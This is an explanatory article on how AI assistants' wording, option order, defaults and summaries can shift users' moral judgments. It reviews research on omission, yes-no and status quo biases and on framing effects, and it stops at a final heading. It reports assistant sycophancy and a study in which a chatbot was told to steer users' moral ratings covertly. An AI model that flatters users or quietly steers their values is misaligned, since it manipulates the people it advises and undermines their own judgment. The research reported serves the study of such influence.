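# How AI assistants change users' moral judgments through framing and the presentation of options

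## What framing is and how a change in moral judgment is measured

A frame is the way a person or program describes a question, fact or option, as distinct from the content of the description. Psychologists have studied framing since 1981, mostly by giving people the same problem in different words and comparing their answers. Framing has become a more practical subject because people now ask AI assistants, which are conversational programs built on large language models (LLMs), what they ought to do. Every answer involves wording, order and a choice of what to mention, and each can affect the user's moral judgment, meaning their view of whether an act is right, wrong or acceptable.

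A woman's father has early dementia, lives alone and wants to stay at home. She asks an assistant whether she should move him into a care home. Suppose three in ten people in his condition who live at home have a serious fall within a year (an invented figure). Two answers to her question could differ in every row of the table below without either containing a false sentence.

| Part of the answer | One version | Another version |
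|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Seven in ten people like him go a year at home without a serious fall." | "Three in ten people like him have a serious fall at home within a year." |
| Order | Staying at home comes first | The care home comes first |
| Options listed | Stay at home, or move to a care home | The same two, plus a daily paid carer and a one-month trial stay |
| Default | "Unless you decide otherwise, he stays where he is." | "Many families at this stage join a care home's waiting list." |
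| Values stressed | His wishes and his right to take risks | His safety and the strain on his daughter |
| Recommendation | "I would keep him at home for now." | "I would start visiting care homes." |

A sensible friend who knew the facts could make either of these recommendations, although a recommendation isn't true or false in the way a fall rate is.

### Same facts, different stress, different options

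The two sentences about falls are equivalence frames, meaning they describe the same facts in different ways. Subtracting the number in one from ten gives the number in the other. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) is a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier experiments) of equivalence frames in which one description names the good outcome and the other names the bad one. It included a pair of descriptions only if the expected outcome was the same under both. It left out experiments that also changed the facts, for example by putting 15 workers in danger instead of 5.

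Unlike the other rows, the row on values shows an emphasis frame, which stresses some true considerations over others. A user can't infer "his daughter is worn out" from "he has a right to take risks", so a user who reads only one of these statements has less information than a user who reads both.

Adding a trial stay goes further because it changes the option set, which is the list of courses of action in an answer. An option set may leave out things the user could do. The default is the option that takes effect if the user chooses nothing else, or the one that the answer presents as normal. Choice architecture is the arrangement of options, defaults and information around a decision. An order effect is a change in judgment caused by the sequence in which cases or options appear. In medicine, a decision aid is a tested leaflet, video or program that carefully sets out the options and helps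 patients weigh them.

Two biases make defaults especially important in moral cases. Status quo bias is a preference for an arrangement because it already exists. Omission bias is a preference for harm caused by inaction over equal or lesser harm caused by action. Both would lead the daughter to leave her father where he is, because he already lives there and a fall in his own kitchen may feel less like her doing than a decline after a move she arranged.

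### Why the kind of change matters

Suppose the daughter would call the move acceptable after reading "three in ten" and wrong after reading "seven in ten". If the two judgments can't both be correct, at least one is mistaken, even if we don't know which. McDonald and colleagues use this point against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral judgments need no support from inference. Intuitionists can reply that supposedly equivalent sentences may carry different information. A doctor who chooses to mention the seven may be hinting that the odds are good, and a patient can reasonably take the hint. It is less clear what an assistant's choice of wording would be evidence of. The reply also applies only to pairs of frames that do carry different information, and a shift in judgment between truly equivalent frames is hard to justify.

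If the daughter changes her judgment after reading about a trial stay, the change is reasonable, because she has learned of an option that she should take into account. The effect of an emphasis frame is harder to evaluate. A sentence about her father's right to take risks might remind her of something she had neglected, or it might distract her from his falls. Researchers can't tell which happened from the size of the shift alone. They also need to know what she had already considered and what the answer left out. Researchers can therefore find equally large changes in moral judgment in two experiments when only one of the changes is justified.

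### From the question to a lasting change

Influence can enter through the user's question, the assistant's answer, the judgment the user then forms, or what remains of that judgment later.

Users' questions usually have a frame already. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) sorted personal questions by whether the user wanted a verdict or help in reaching one. A user who writes "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" wants a verdict, while one who writes "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" wants help in reaching one. In two public collections of conversations, users wanted a verdict in more than 90% of messages about beliefs, a category that covers both moral verdicts and interpretations of other people's behavior, compared with about 45% of messages about choosing an action. People seem to ask for options more often when they are deciding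 what to do than when they are judging whether something was fair.

At the second point, the assistant may take the user's side. This tendency to agree with users or approve of what they did is called sycophancy. For example, a daughter who writes "I can't go on like this" may get a different answer from one who writes "he begged me not to".

On the third point, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a group of real conversations in which users kept asking things like "am I doing the right thing" about spending, dating and careers. They answered the assistant's verdicts with "you're right" and "I'll do it", and often adopted its moral vocabulary. This suggests influence, but a transcript cannot show whether the assistant changed anyone's mind, as Anthropic's study of its own assistant, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), acknowledges. Experiments can show whether such a change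 occurred. On the fourth point, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used a chatbot instructed to guide users' ratings up or down without telling them.

### Measuring a change

Researchers can give separate groups different versions of an answer and compare the groups, or they can question the same people twice. If researchers assign people to groups at random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the version. Questioning the same people twice shows whose judgment changed and in which direction. But people also change their minds just from reconsidering a question, so a before-and-after study needs a comparison group that reads something neutral. People who see both versions may also notice the similarity and keep their answers consistent. Separate groups are far more common in this field. McDonald and colleagues counted 86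 studies that used separate groups and 19 that used the same people.

The simplest measure is the difference in percentage points. In an invented experiment, 200 people read the "three in ten" version, and 120 of them (60%) call the move acceptable. Another 200 read the "seven in ten" version, and 90 (45%) call it acceptable, a difference of 15 percentage points.

In the invented example, the difference of 15 people in 100 is a net change, and the frame may affect more people than that. Perhaps 25 in 100 would go from "wrong" to "acceptable" and 10 would go the other way, so the frame would affect 35 even though the net change is 15. Comparing separate groups cannot show how many people change in each direction. McDonald and colleagues fault an earlier meta-analysis for inferring from the gap between groups that about 80% of moral intuitions stay the same.

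An odds ratio is the odds of an answer in one group divided by the odds in another. The odds are the share of people who give the answer divided by the share who don't. In the invented experiment, the odds are 60/40, or 1.5, in one group and 45/55, or about 0.82, in the other, so the odds ratio is about 1.83. People in the first group were a third more likely to accept the move (60% against 45%), not 83% more likely. The same 15-point difference gives a much larger odds ratio when the percentages are low. For example, a rise from 5% to 20%, also invented, has an odds ratio of 4.75.

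Cheng and colleagues analyzed about 140,000 messages that 52 people donated from their chat histories. For a given person, the odds that a personal question asked the assistant to supply the interpretation, judgment, decision or text rose by a factor of 1.40 a year (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 1.63). At that rate, someone who began by asking for this in half of their personal questions would do so in about 58% of them a year later. The share among all messages, including coding and factual queries, stayed flat.

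Cohen's d, which suits ratings, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Suppose one group gives the move an average rating of 4.6 on a seven-point scale, another gives it 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1.5. Then d is 0.6/1.5, or 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Groups with a d of 0.4 overlap heavily. If the scores are bell-shaped, a random member of the higher group would outscore a random member of the lower one about 61 times in 100.

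Values of d from different experiments are not always comparable. Researchers who question the same people twice often divide the average change by the standard deviation of the individual changes, which can be smaller than that of the scores. In an invented example where the average change is again 0.6 and the individual changes have a standard deviation of 1.0, d is 0.6, though the shift is the same size as before. McDonald and colleagues found 0.50 with separate groups and 0.67 with the same people, before any correction for unpublished studies. They warn against reading the second figure as a stronger effect.

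A paired test presents the same question or answer in two equivalent versions to see whether the result changes. It works on people, and also works well on AI assistants because a tester can open a fresh conversation in which the assistant has no trace of the first version.

### Rating, choosing and acting

The daughter might rate the move as acceptable, choose the paid carer from the list, and six months later have arranged neither. Her judgment, her choice and her later action are different results, and an experiment usually measures one of them. McDonald and colleagues tried to keep to judgments. They excluded games in which people accept or reject offers of money, and decisions about one's own surgery, but they counted medical decisions for somebody else as moral judgments, so the care-home question would qualify.

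The boundary between judgment and choice is hard to maintain in practice. Nearly half of their effect sizes came from the disease problem devised by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which asks people which of two public health programs they would favor, and that looks a lot like a choice. Changing a rating also has few consequences for the person who does it. A daughter who moves her father out of his house has to spend money and may lose his trust, so a frame that shifts her rating by half a point may have no effect on what she does, or may change her decision if she was already close to making it.

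### How many people ask

More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. About half of American adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily, according to Pew Research Center (2026). How many of them ask moral questions is much harder to estimate, because the large surveys cover only related uses. One in ten American adults told Pew Research Center that they use chatbots for emotional support. In Britain, a poll of 2,000 adults for the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, found that 21% of adults and 42% of Generation Z adults use chatbots for personal guidance, as reported in Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* (2026).

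Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, found that 27% of online American adults use AI for emotional or social purposes, a broad category that includes amusement. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's report on the survey, 53% of that group, or about one in seven online American adults, turn to AI for advice on difficult situations.

Conversation logs give lower figures because they count messages or conversations, most of which concern other things. Anthropic found that about 6% of roughly 639,000 conversations, one per user, sought personal guidance. Ethics was one of its nine categories, but the company filed each conversation under its most prominent topic, and four others (health, career, relationships and money) accounted for 76%. It would probably have filed the care-home question under health or relationships, so a count of "ethics" conversations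 would miss it. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) took a stricter approach with 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and found that 92 of them (0.9%) sought advice. In 23 of those 92, important values conflicted, as safety and independence do for the father. A quarter is a strikingly high share, but the sample is small.

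In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), whose 121 participants were not a representative sample, 45% asked a chatbot about personal decisions at least a few times a week and 12% never did. People can ask a chatbot for advice without trusting it much. In a survey of 1,099 American adult citizens (YouGov, 2026), 23% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, while 64% trusted it not much or not at all.

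*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) includes the most direct question. Its two studies asked 695 American adults how often they seek moral advice from an AI chatbot, but the paper does not report what share ask at all. Religious people asked more often. The correlation was 0.21 and 0.27 for how religious people considered themselves, and 0.31 and 0.33 for how often they prayed or attended services (0 would mean no link and 1 a perfect one). Even the highest correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in how often people asked.

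A general habit of seeking moral advice from family, friends and other sources accounted for most of the link between religious practice and consulting chatbots for moral advice. A belief that chatbots have authority on moral matters accounted for a smaller part. After Zheng and colleagues controlled for these factors and for open-mindedness, religious practice had almost no association with consulting chatbots in the first study and a small one in the second. This suggests that believers who consult a chatbot do so in addition to asking the people they already turn to. Zheng and colleagues do not claim that these believers follow the chatbot's advice.

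## How an assistant's answer comes to favor one option

If an assistant advises the daughter to leave her father at home, probably nobody at the company that made it wanted that answer. Developers train the underlying model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In fine-tuning, they adjust it with sample conversations and ratings of its answers until it responds as an assistant should. Either stage can leave the model favoring one kind of option, perhaps because that advice is common in the text or because raters tended to like it.

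Researchers usually look for a lean with paired tests. No users take part, so a test can run to tens of thousands of questions.

### Doing nothing and answering "no"

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave the same dilemmas to several models and to human participants. They asked the models either to advise a person facing a dilemma or to answer as that person would. The topics included assisted suicide and whistleblowing, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

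In the first study, Cheung and colleagues compared the models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. Some dilemmas were collective action problems, which set a person's own interest against the greater good. The participants gave less altruistic answers to these than the models, which had nothing to lose. The other dilemmas set cost-benefit reasoning against a moral rule. On these, the models usually endorsed inaction over action, and did so more than the participants, exaggerating the omission bias that people already have.

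In the second study by Cheung and colleagues, most models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, a bias that the participants did not share. In a draft of the study, GPT-4o was the only model without this bias. The draft had 490 participants, and the published version had 474.

Suppose a nurse learns that her hospital has billed patients for treatments it never gave. She can report the fraud, in which case some of her colleagues will lose their jobs, or she can keep quiet. She might phrase the question to an assistant in either of two ways.

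| Her question | What "yes" advises | What "no" advises |
|---|---|---|
| "Should I report the fraud?" | Report it | Keep quiet |
| "Should I keep quiet about the fraud?" | Keep quiet | Report it |

Someone with a settled view on reporting a fraud will answer "yes" to "Should I report it?" and "no" to "Should I stay silent?", or the reverse. A model that answers "no" to both advises silence in the first conversation and reporting in the second, though the fraud and the colleagues are the same.

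Asking both questions also lets researchers separate a model's tendency to answer "no" from its tendency to favor inaction. Suppose a model favors reporting in 20% of its answers to the first question and 60% of its answers to the second. If the tendency to answer "no" is equally strong for both questions, it lowers the first figure and raises the second by the same amount. The average, 40%, is the model's support for reporting without the effect of the wording, and half the difference, 20 points, is the effect of the tendency to answer "no". If people's support for reporting, measured by the same average, is 55%, the model leans 15 points further toward inaction than they do. A researcher who asked only the first question would see 20% and attribute the low figure entirely to omission bias.

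Dilemmas written by psychologists may not be much like the problems people bring to a chatbot, so for the third study Cheung and colleagues adapted everyday dilemmas from Reddit posts and recruited 491 participants. PsyPost reports that the models again showed strong omission and yes–no biases, while the participants showed neither. On these everyday problems, the omission bias therefore looks more like a trait of the models than an exaggerated human habit.

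### Why fine-tuning is the main suspect

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that both biases probably arise when developers fine-tune models for use as chatbots. Models could instead have absorbed omission bias from the human-written text they learn from, but then they should already have it before fine-tuning.

This finding traces the preference to fine-tuning but doesn't show which part of fine-tuning causes it. Fine-tuning can combine sample conversations, ratings and safety training, and any of these could be responsible. One plausible guess is that assistants learn to turn down harmful requests, then carry the habit of answering "no" or "don't" into dilemmas where doing nothing also harms someone. Fine-tuning can also push toward "yes", since a sycophantic assistant would give that answer to a user who plainly hopes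 for it. The comparison is also a little uneven, because a model without fine-tuning continues a text rather than replying to a question. Researchers therefore have to word the text so that its continuation amounts to an answer.

### Plans that already exist

In *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović (2026) tested chatbots for status quo bias. Their policy questions set climate goals against other things people care about, such as animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes two versions of one question. In the first, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should have to pause during bird migration, which would cut their emissions savings by 1%, and the chatbot advises against requiring the pause. In the second, the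 pause is already policy, the staffer asks whether to repeal it, and the same chatbot advises keeping it.

Wynes and colleagues built 24 scenarios by combining the four topics with three roles for the user and two phrasings. They set the size of the trade-off at every whole percentage from 1 to 100, and ran each version once as a new initiative and once as an existing one. This produced 4,800 questions (24 × 100 × 2) for each of six chatbots, and 28,800 responses in all. A separate AI model sorted the responses into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear", and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

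In the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), chatbots advised going ahead with a plan 70% of the time when it was already in place and 34% of the time when it was new. The advice must have changed in at least 36 of every 100 matched pairs. The chatbots behaved similarly, and only 6.2% of the variation depended on which one was answering.

Wynes and colleagues report an odds ratio of 7.5, but the pooled percentages give about 4.5. The odds of a recommendation to go ahead are 70/30, or 2.33, for existing plans and 34/66, or about 0.52, for new ones. They likely got a higher figure because they used a multilevel model, which would also produce the share of variation per chatbot they report (6.2%). This kind of regression gives each chatbot, and often each scenario, its own baseline odds and estimates how much the frame multiplies them. The resulting odds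 ratio is normally larger than one from pooled percentages, even if the frame has the same effect everywhere.

Take two invented scenarios in which the true ratio is 7.5. Chatbots support the new plan in 12% of answers to the first scenario and 56% of answers to the second. Multiplying the odds by 7.5 raises these to 51% and 91%. The averages are 34% for new plans and just under 71% for existing ones, almost exactly the percentages in the real study, yet the odds ratio between the averages is only about 4.6. Averaging pulls percentages toward the middle of the scale, where a given gap in points makes for a smaller ratio of odds. (The treatment of "unclear" responses could also contribute, if one calculation includes them and the other doesn't.)

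Advice to go ahead was about twice as common for existing plans. Neither ratio means that it was 7.5 times as common. *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (DeWeerdt, 2026) mistakenly describes the models as "7.5 times more likely" to advise staying the course than changing it.

It is less clear that status quo bias is the cause. In the turbine example, a chatbot that habitually answers "no" would reject both the staffer's proposal to introduce the pause and the proposal to repeal it. So would a chatbot with an omission bias, because introducing a policy and repealing one are both actions. Asking "Should we keep the pause?" as well as "Should we repeal it?" would at least distinguish the habit of answering "no" from the two biases.

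A careful adviser could reasonably favor existing policies a little, because the two versions are not strictly equivalent. If a policy already exists, people may have planned around it, somebody once judged it worthwhile, and repealing it takes work. A gap of 36 points across trade-offs of every size from 1% to 100% is harder to justify, especially if the answers don't include any of these reasons. Wynes suggests that favoring the status quo might be good in areas such as proven medical advice, but objects to it on climate because the existing arrangements produce high emissions.

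The status quo bias was weaker or absent in the study's consumer choices. The chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to a pretend user whose old car was electric. The researchers call this result tentative, and they found no strong sign of the bias in advice on recipes or home heating. The chatbots recommended electric cars more often to Norwegians than to Canadians, but in both countries they recommended them less often than people were already buying them.

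### What a summary does to its source

An assistant can also slant advice by how it reports what it has read. If the daughter pasted in a care home's inspection report and asked for the main points, the answer would influence her before she asked for a recommendation.

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. They used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to label each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and counted a change of framing whenever the two labels differed. This happened in 21.86% of cases on average. On the product reviews, the rate ranged from 14.5% for Llama-3-8B to 34.5% for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model that raised the average considerably.

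Most of these changes were mild. In the product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, so the summaries tended to play down praise. Only 1.4% to 2.2% of reviews, depending on the model, changed from negative to positive. The labels are also debatable. In one review, a customer praises a tablet's apps, complains about its storage and battery, and says they are returning it. GPT-4o-mini labeled the review neutral and a summary of it negative, but many readers would call the summary fair, since it mentions both the apps and the return.

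To test whether summaries overweight the opening of a text, Alessa and colleagues split each original into three equal parts. They turned each part and the summary into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then computed how similar the summary was to each part. They counted a summary as biased if its similarity to the beginning exceeded its similarity to the middle by more than 0.05, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. By this measure, 5.94% of summaries were biased. Some of these may still be good summaries, because writers often put their main point first.

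Both figures are higher in the published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), which covers more models. The share with changed framing is 26.42%, and the share that overweights the opening is 10.12%.

The published paper adds an experiment on buyers. Of the people who read a chatbot's summary of a product review, 84% said they would buy the product, compared with 52% of those who read the original. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports this as customers being 32% more likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms. The researchers deliberately picked summaries that changed the framing in extreme and rare ways, such as from negative to positive. Only 70 people took part, and they were choosing things like headsets and radios. The experiment shows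 that a badly slanted summary can change what people say they would buy, but it doesn't show how much the average summary does, and it has no direct bearing on moral judgment.

Telling Llama-3-8B to be an unbiased summarizer and not to alter the sentiment did little to prevent the slant. Its rate of changed framing went from 14.5% to 15.2% on the reviews and from 21.9% to 21.0% on the interviews. The most effective fix for the framing of reviews made negative words less likely, but it lowered the rate only to 13.6% and raised the share of summaries that gave too much weight to the opening from 7.0% to 18.4%.

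### Early options in a long list

If the daughter asks for a good care home nearby, an assistant with web access may have dozens to choose from and name three. Its choice can depend on the order in which the homes were listed when it received them. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave open models from four families (Qwen3, Gemma, Llama and Phi) lists of 5 to 160 options, each with exactly one correct answer. The tasks included medical diagnosis and factual questions, but none called for a moral judgment. Accuracy fell as the lists grew, and the models tended to pick options near the top.

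To check that position was responsible, Lin and colleagues kept the wrong options the same and moved only the correct one. Models chose it less often the later it came, and this effect grew with the length of the list. Padding the question with irrelevant text did not produce the same decline, so the length of the prompt alone can't explain it. The researchers also shuffled the options several times and combined the answers. With 160 options, this raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on two of the tasks.

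This weakness matters less for a typical moral question, which has only a few options, but order can affect a model's answer even when there are only two. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) showed five models pairs of moral violations, such as an act of physical harm and an act of disloyalty, and asked which was worse. They used each model's choices to rank the kinds of violation at six levels of severity, then repeated the test with the order reversed within every pair. In 26 of the 30 comparisons (five models at six levels), the reversal changed the ranking or the way in which the choices failed to form one. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in the original order and the second-least bad in the reversed order.

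### Certainty about who gets the kidney

An answer can also favor one option by presenting it with too much certainty. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared several models' choices about which patient should receive a donated kidney with people's choices. The models weighed the patients' characteristics differently than people did. They also rarely expressed indecision, even when the researchers gave them a way to do so, such as flipping a coin, while people sometimes declined to choose.

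Suppose 55% of people would give the kidney to the younger of two patients, 35% to the older, and 10% would flip a coin (invented figures). A model that picks the younger patient every time agrees with the most popular view, so it would pass a test that checks only for agreement with the majority. But a user who asks it for advice would not learn that nearly half of people would choose differently. Dickerson and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a small number of examples often made the models more consistent and brought their indecision closer to people's. This fits with Cheung and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning shapes how a model handles dilemmas, for better or worse.

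### Whether these are moral leanings at all

A model may have no moral leaning to measure if its answer depends on whether the question ends in "report it" or "keep quiet". *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) raises this objection to earlier research, much of which used dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change the models' answers. The paper describes the earlier results as "confounded by biases" and concludes that the field's previous claims about models' moral judgments "cannot be upheld".

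Wasson and colleagues sharpen the objection by arguing that a model that weighs moral values should be consistent across pairs. If it treats A as worse than B and B as worse than C, it should treat A as worse than C. They tested this in 60 sets of choices. In 36 of them, the model's choices weakly fitted a single ranking, meaning that it favored the higher-ranked violation at least half the time. In only 8 did it do so at least 90% of the time. But when they averaged each model's choices over all its sets, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad, much as most people rank them. For at least three of these models, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. Researchers who saw only the averages could have concluded that the models had a stable moral outlook, which the individual answers don't support.

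How much this weakens a claim depends on what is being claimed. "Models are more altruistic than people" describes a trait, so it would be undermined if rewording the dilemmas reversed the result. "The advice changes when the question does" is about sensitivity to prompts, so evidence of more sensitivity strengthens it. Omission bias falls somewhere between the two. Cheung and colleagues found it with both wordings combined and again in the Reddit dilemmas, and random sensitivity to wording would not consistently favor inaction. But the bias is an average, and a user gets one answer to one wording. An assistant that leans toward inaction overall could still tell the nurse to report the fraud if she asked whether she should keep quiet.

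Whether the lean reflects anything like a moral value hardly matters to the nurse, who gets the same advice either way. It matters more to a developer, who could try to correct a consistent lean by retraining but would first have to make an inconsistent model give the same answer each time.

Most of this evidence comes from models that their makers have since replaced. The first draft of *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung and colleagues) used GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of them, so the problem was not limited to one company's models.

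Newer models are not clearly less susceptible to these effects. Two models from 2026 favored existing plans, as did the six that Wynes and colleagues tested first. In Alessa and colleagues' study, the average rate at which models changed the framing rose when two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, were added. If the figures for the original four stayed the same, the two new ones must have averaged about 35%. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest of the five models that Wasson and colleagues tested, but reversing the order still changed its results at three of the six levels of severity. They ran all five without the step-by-step reasoning that many assistants now do before answering, and they note that models allowed to elaborate first have reached different conclusions in other experiments. A reasoning model might treat "Should I report it?" and "Should I keep quiet?" as the same question, but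 none of these moral experiments shows how often that happens.

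## Wording and order

Even an assistant that favored no side would have to choose the wording and order of its answer. Psychologists have measured how much wording and order affect people's moral judgments, nearly always with questionnaires rather than chatbots. Their results give some idea of how much an assistant's answer could change a user's judgment, though a conversation differs from a questionnaire in several ways.

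### The disease problem

In a problem Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, the United States expects a disease to kill 600 people and must choose between a program with a certain result and one that is a gamble. One group of participants read descriptions of the results in terms of lives saved, and another read them in terms of deaths.

| Wording | Sure program | Gamble | Chose the sure program |
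|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people live | 1/3 chance that all 600 live, 2/3 chance that nobody does | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 22% |

The two sure programs are identical, because if 200 of the 600 live, 400 die. The gambles are identical too. Whether someone prefers certainty or a chance of saving everyone, they should choose the same program under either wording. Yet support for the sure program was 50 percentage points lower when the description mentioned deaths.

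Tversky and Kahneman's explanation comes from prospect theory, their account of how people make risky choices. According to the theory, people think of results as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. The wording sets the reference point. "Saved" suggests a starting point at which all 600 people are dead, so every survivor is a gain, while "die" suggests one at which everyone is alive, so every death is a loss.

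A simple example shows how this reverses the choice. Suppose the felt value of a number of lives is its square root (the theory's own curve is different but bends the same way). Saving 200 people for certain is then worth about 14.1, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 24.5, or about 8.2, so the sure program seems better. In the other wording, 400 certain deaths feel like −20, and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths feels like two-thirds of −24.5, or about −16.3, so the gamble seems less bad. Loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, isn't needed for this result and wouldn't change it, since doubling both losses would still leave the gamble ahead.

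A rival explanation is that the two descriptions give people different information. The psychologist David Mandel argues that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". The sure program might then turn out better than stated under the first wording and worse under the second, so it could be rational to prefer it only under the first. Other psychologists, including Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie, have studied what a speaker's choice of words can imply, such as when a doctor's wording hints that the odds are good.

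Mandel's reading fits poorly with Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. Their participants answered two problems, one worded as lives saved and the other as deaths. If people simply took the numbers as minimums, the wording should have affected answers to both problems equally, but answers to the second moved toward an even split. Participants who already knew about framing effects, and presumably knew that the numbers were exact, were no less affected than the rest. These results are weaker evidence against the idea of a speaker's hint, because people might discount a hint after seeing the opposite one.

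The two explanations suggest different remedies for an assistant. If users read the figures as minimums, writing "exactly 200" would be enough. If the wording sets a reference point, the assistant would have to give both numbers.

### How large the effect usually is

Later experiments mostly found smaller effects than the original one. The meta-analysis by McDonald and colleagues covered 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found an average d of 0.50 in comparisons between separate groups. This is less than half the original effect, a gap of 50 percentage points, which corresponds to a d of about 1.2 to 1.4.

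Even 0.50 is probably too high because of publication bias, the tendency for studies with larger effects to be published more often. Small experiments with small effects were largely missing from the literature, and suspiciously many results were right around the threshold for statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues corrected for this with a method called trim-and-fill, which adds imaginary results until the small experiments scatter evenly around the average. They added 93, more than a quarter of the final total, and the estimate fell to 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28). This corrected figure is rough because the method assumes that missing studies explain the whole imbalance.

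In a choice that splits people evenly, a d of 0.22 corresponds to a difference of about 9 or 10 percentage points in the share who choose an option. This assumes that people's leanings toward or away from the option form a bell curve, that people choose the option if they are past the midpoint, and that switching frames shifts the whole curve by 0.22 standard deviations. If the shift is centered on the midpoint, the share who choose the option goes from 45.6% to 54.4%, just under 9 points. A logistic curve, which has a slightly different shape, gives about 10.

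The same slide matters much less when most people agree. If 95% of people already favor an option, it adds only about 2 points.

These averages reflect the disease problem more than moral judgment in general. Of the 243 effect sizes that McDonald and colleagues sorted by scenario, 116 came from the original problem and 91 from variants that changed the number of lives or replaced the disease with another catastrophe. Only 36 came from other scenarios, which are closer to the daughter's question about the care home. The average was 0.53 for the variants and 0.46 for everything except the original problem. If each effect size counts equally, this implies an average of roughly 0.3 for the remaining 36, before any correction for publication bias.

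The effect doesn't seem to depend on extreme stakes. It was 0.51 in scenarios that put lives at risk and 0.43 in the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Results were also similar for students and non-students, and for online and in-person experiments.

### Does this make moral judgment unreliable?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who worked on the meta-analysis, has long argued that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without supporting arguments. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that we need to know how often framing changes someone's verdict, not just that the effect exists.

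One of Demaree-Cotton's examples is an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron about a man who lies to sell a car that may soon break down. Participants judged the lie when the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. Of those who read the stranger version first, 88% judged it worse to lie to the friend than to the stranger, compared with 66% of those who read the friend version first. Demaree-Cotton takes this to mean that the order decided the verdict for 22% of people and made no difference for the other 78%. Across the published effects she collected, the share of people unaffected averaged 80%. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief is unjustified if it has a 45% chance of being wrong. Demaree-Cotton thinks 80% stability is probably enough for a belief to count as justified until somebody finds a reason to doubt it.

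McDonald and colleagues reject this inference because the gap between two groups shows only the net change. In the car case, 34% see no difference in one order and 12% see none in the other, so the order could change the answers of anywhere from 22% to 46% of people. The upper limit applies if everyone who sees no difference in one order would see one in the other. Demaree-Cotton assumes that nobody moves against the general trend, so her 80% is the highest possible share of stable judgments.

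Her figure is too pessimistic in another respect, because a person whose verdict depends on the frame is right under one frame and wrong under the other. If people meet each frame equally often, a 20% chance of a changed verdict produces only a 10% chance of an error caused by the frame. (People can of course also be wrong under both frames, which no framing experiment would detect.)

The two sides also partly measure different things. Demaree-Cotton left out the disease problem because participants choose a program rather than say what is morally right, and she suspects that questions about choices produce larger effects. The disease problem and its variants supply about 85% of the effect sizes in the meta-analysis.

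Asking the same people twice would settle some of this. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did so for four types of framing and concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments, though not all, are unreliable. As *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) points out, counting changed verdicts misses people who keep their verdict but come to hold it more strongly or more weakly. A daughter who still thinks the move is wrong, but only barely, is easier to persuade in the next conversation.

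How much instability is too much depends partly on how serious a mistake would be. The philosopher Joshua May has defended moral beliefs by arguing that framing changes only a minority of them, and only slightly. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) reply in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* that even this would be a problem. A one-in-five chance that the verdict depends on the wording seems tolerable for an imaginary trolley, but much less so for a decision about where the father will live.

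### Which case comes first

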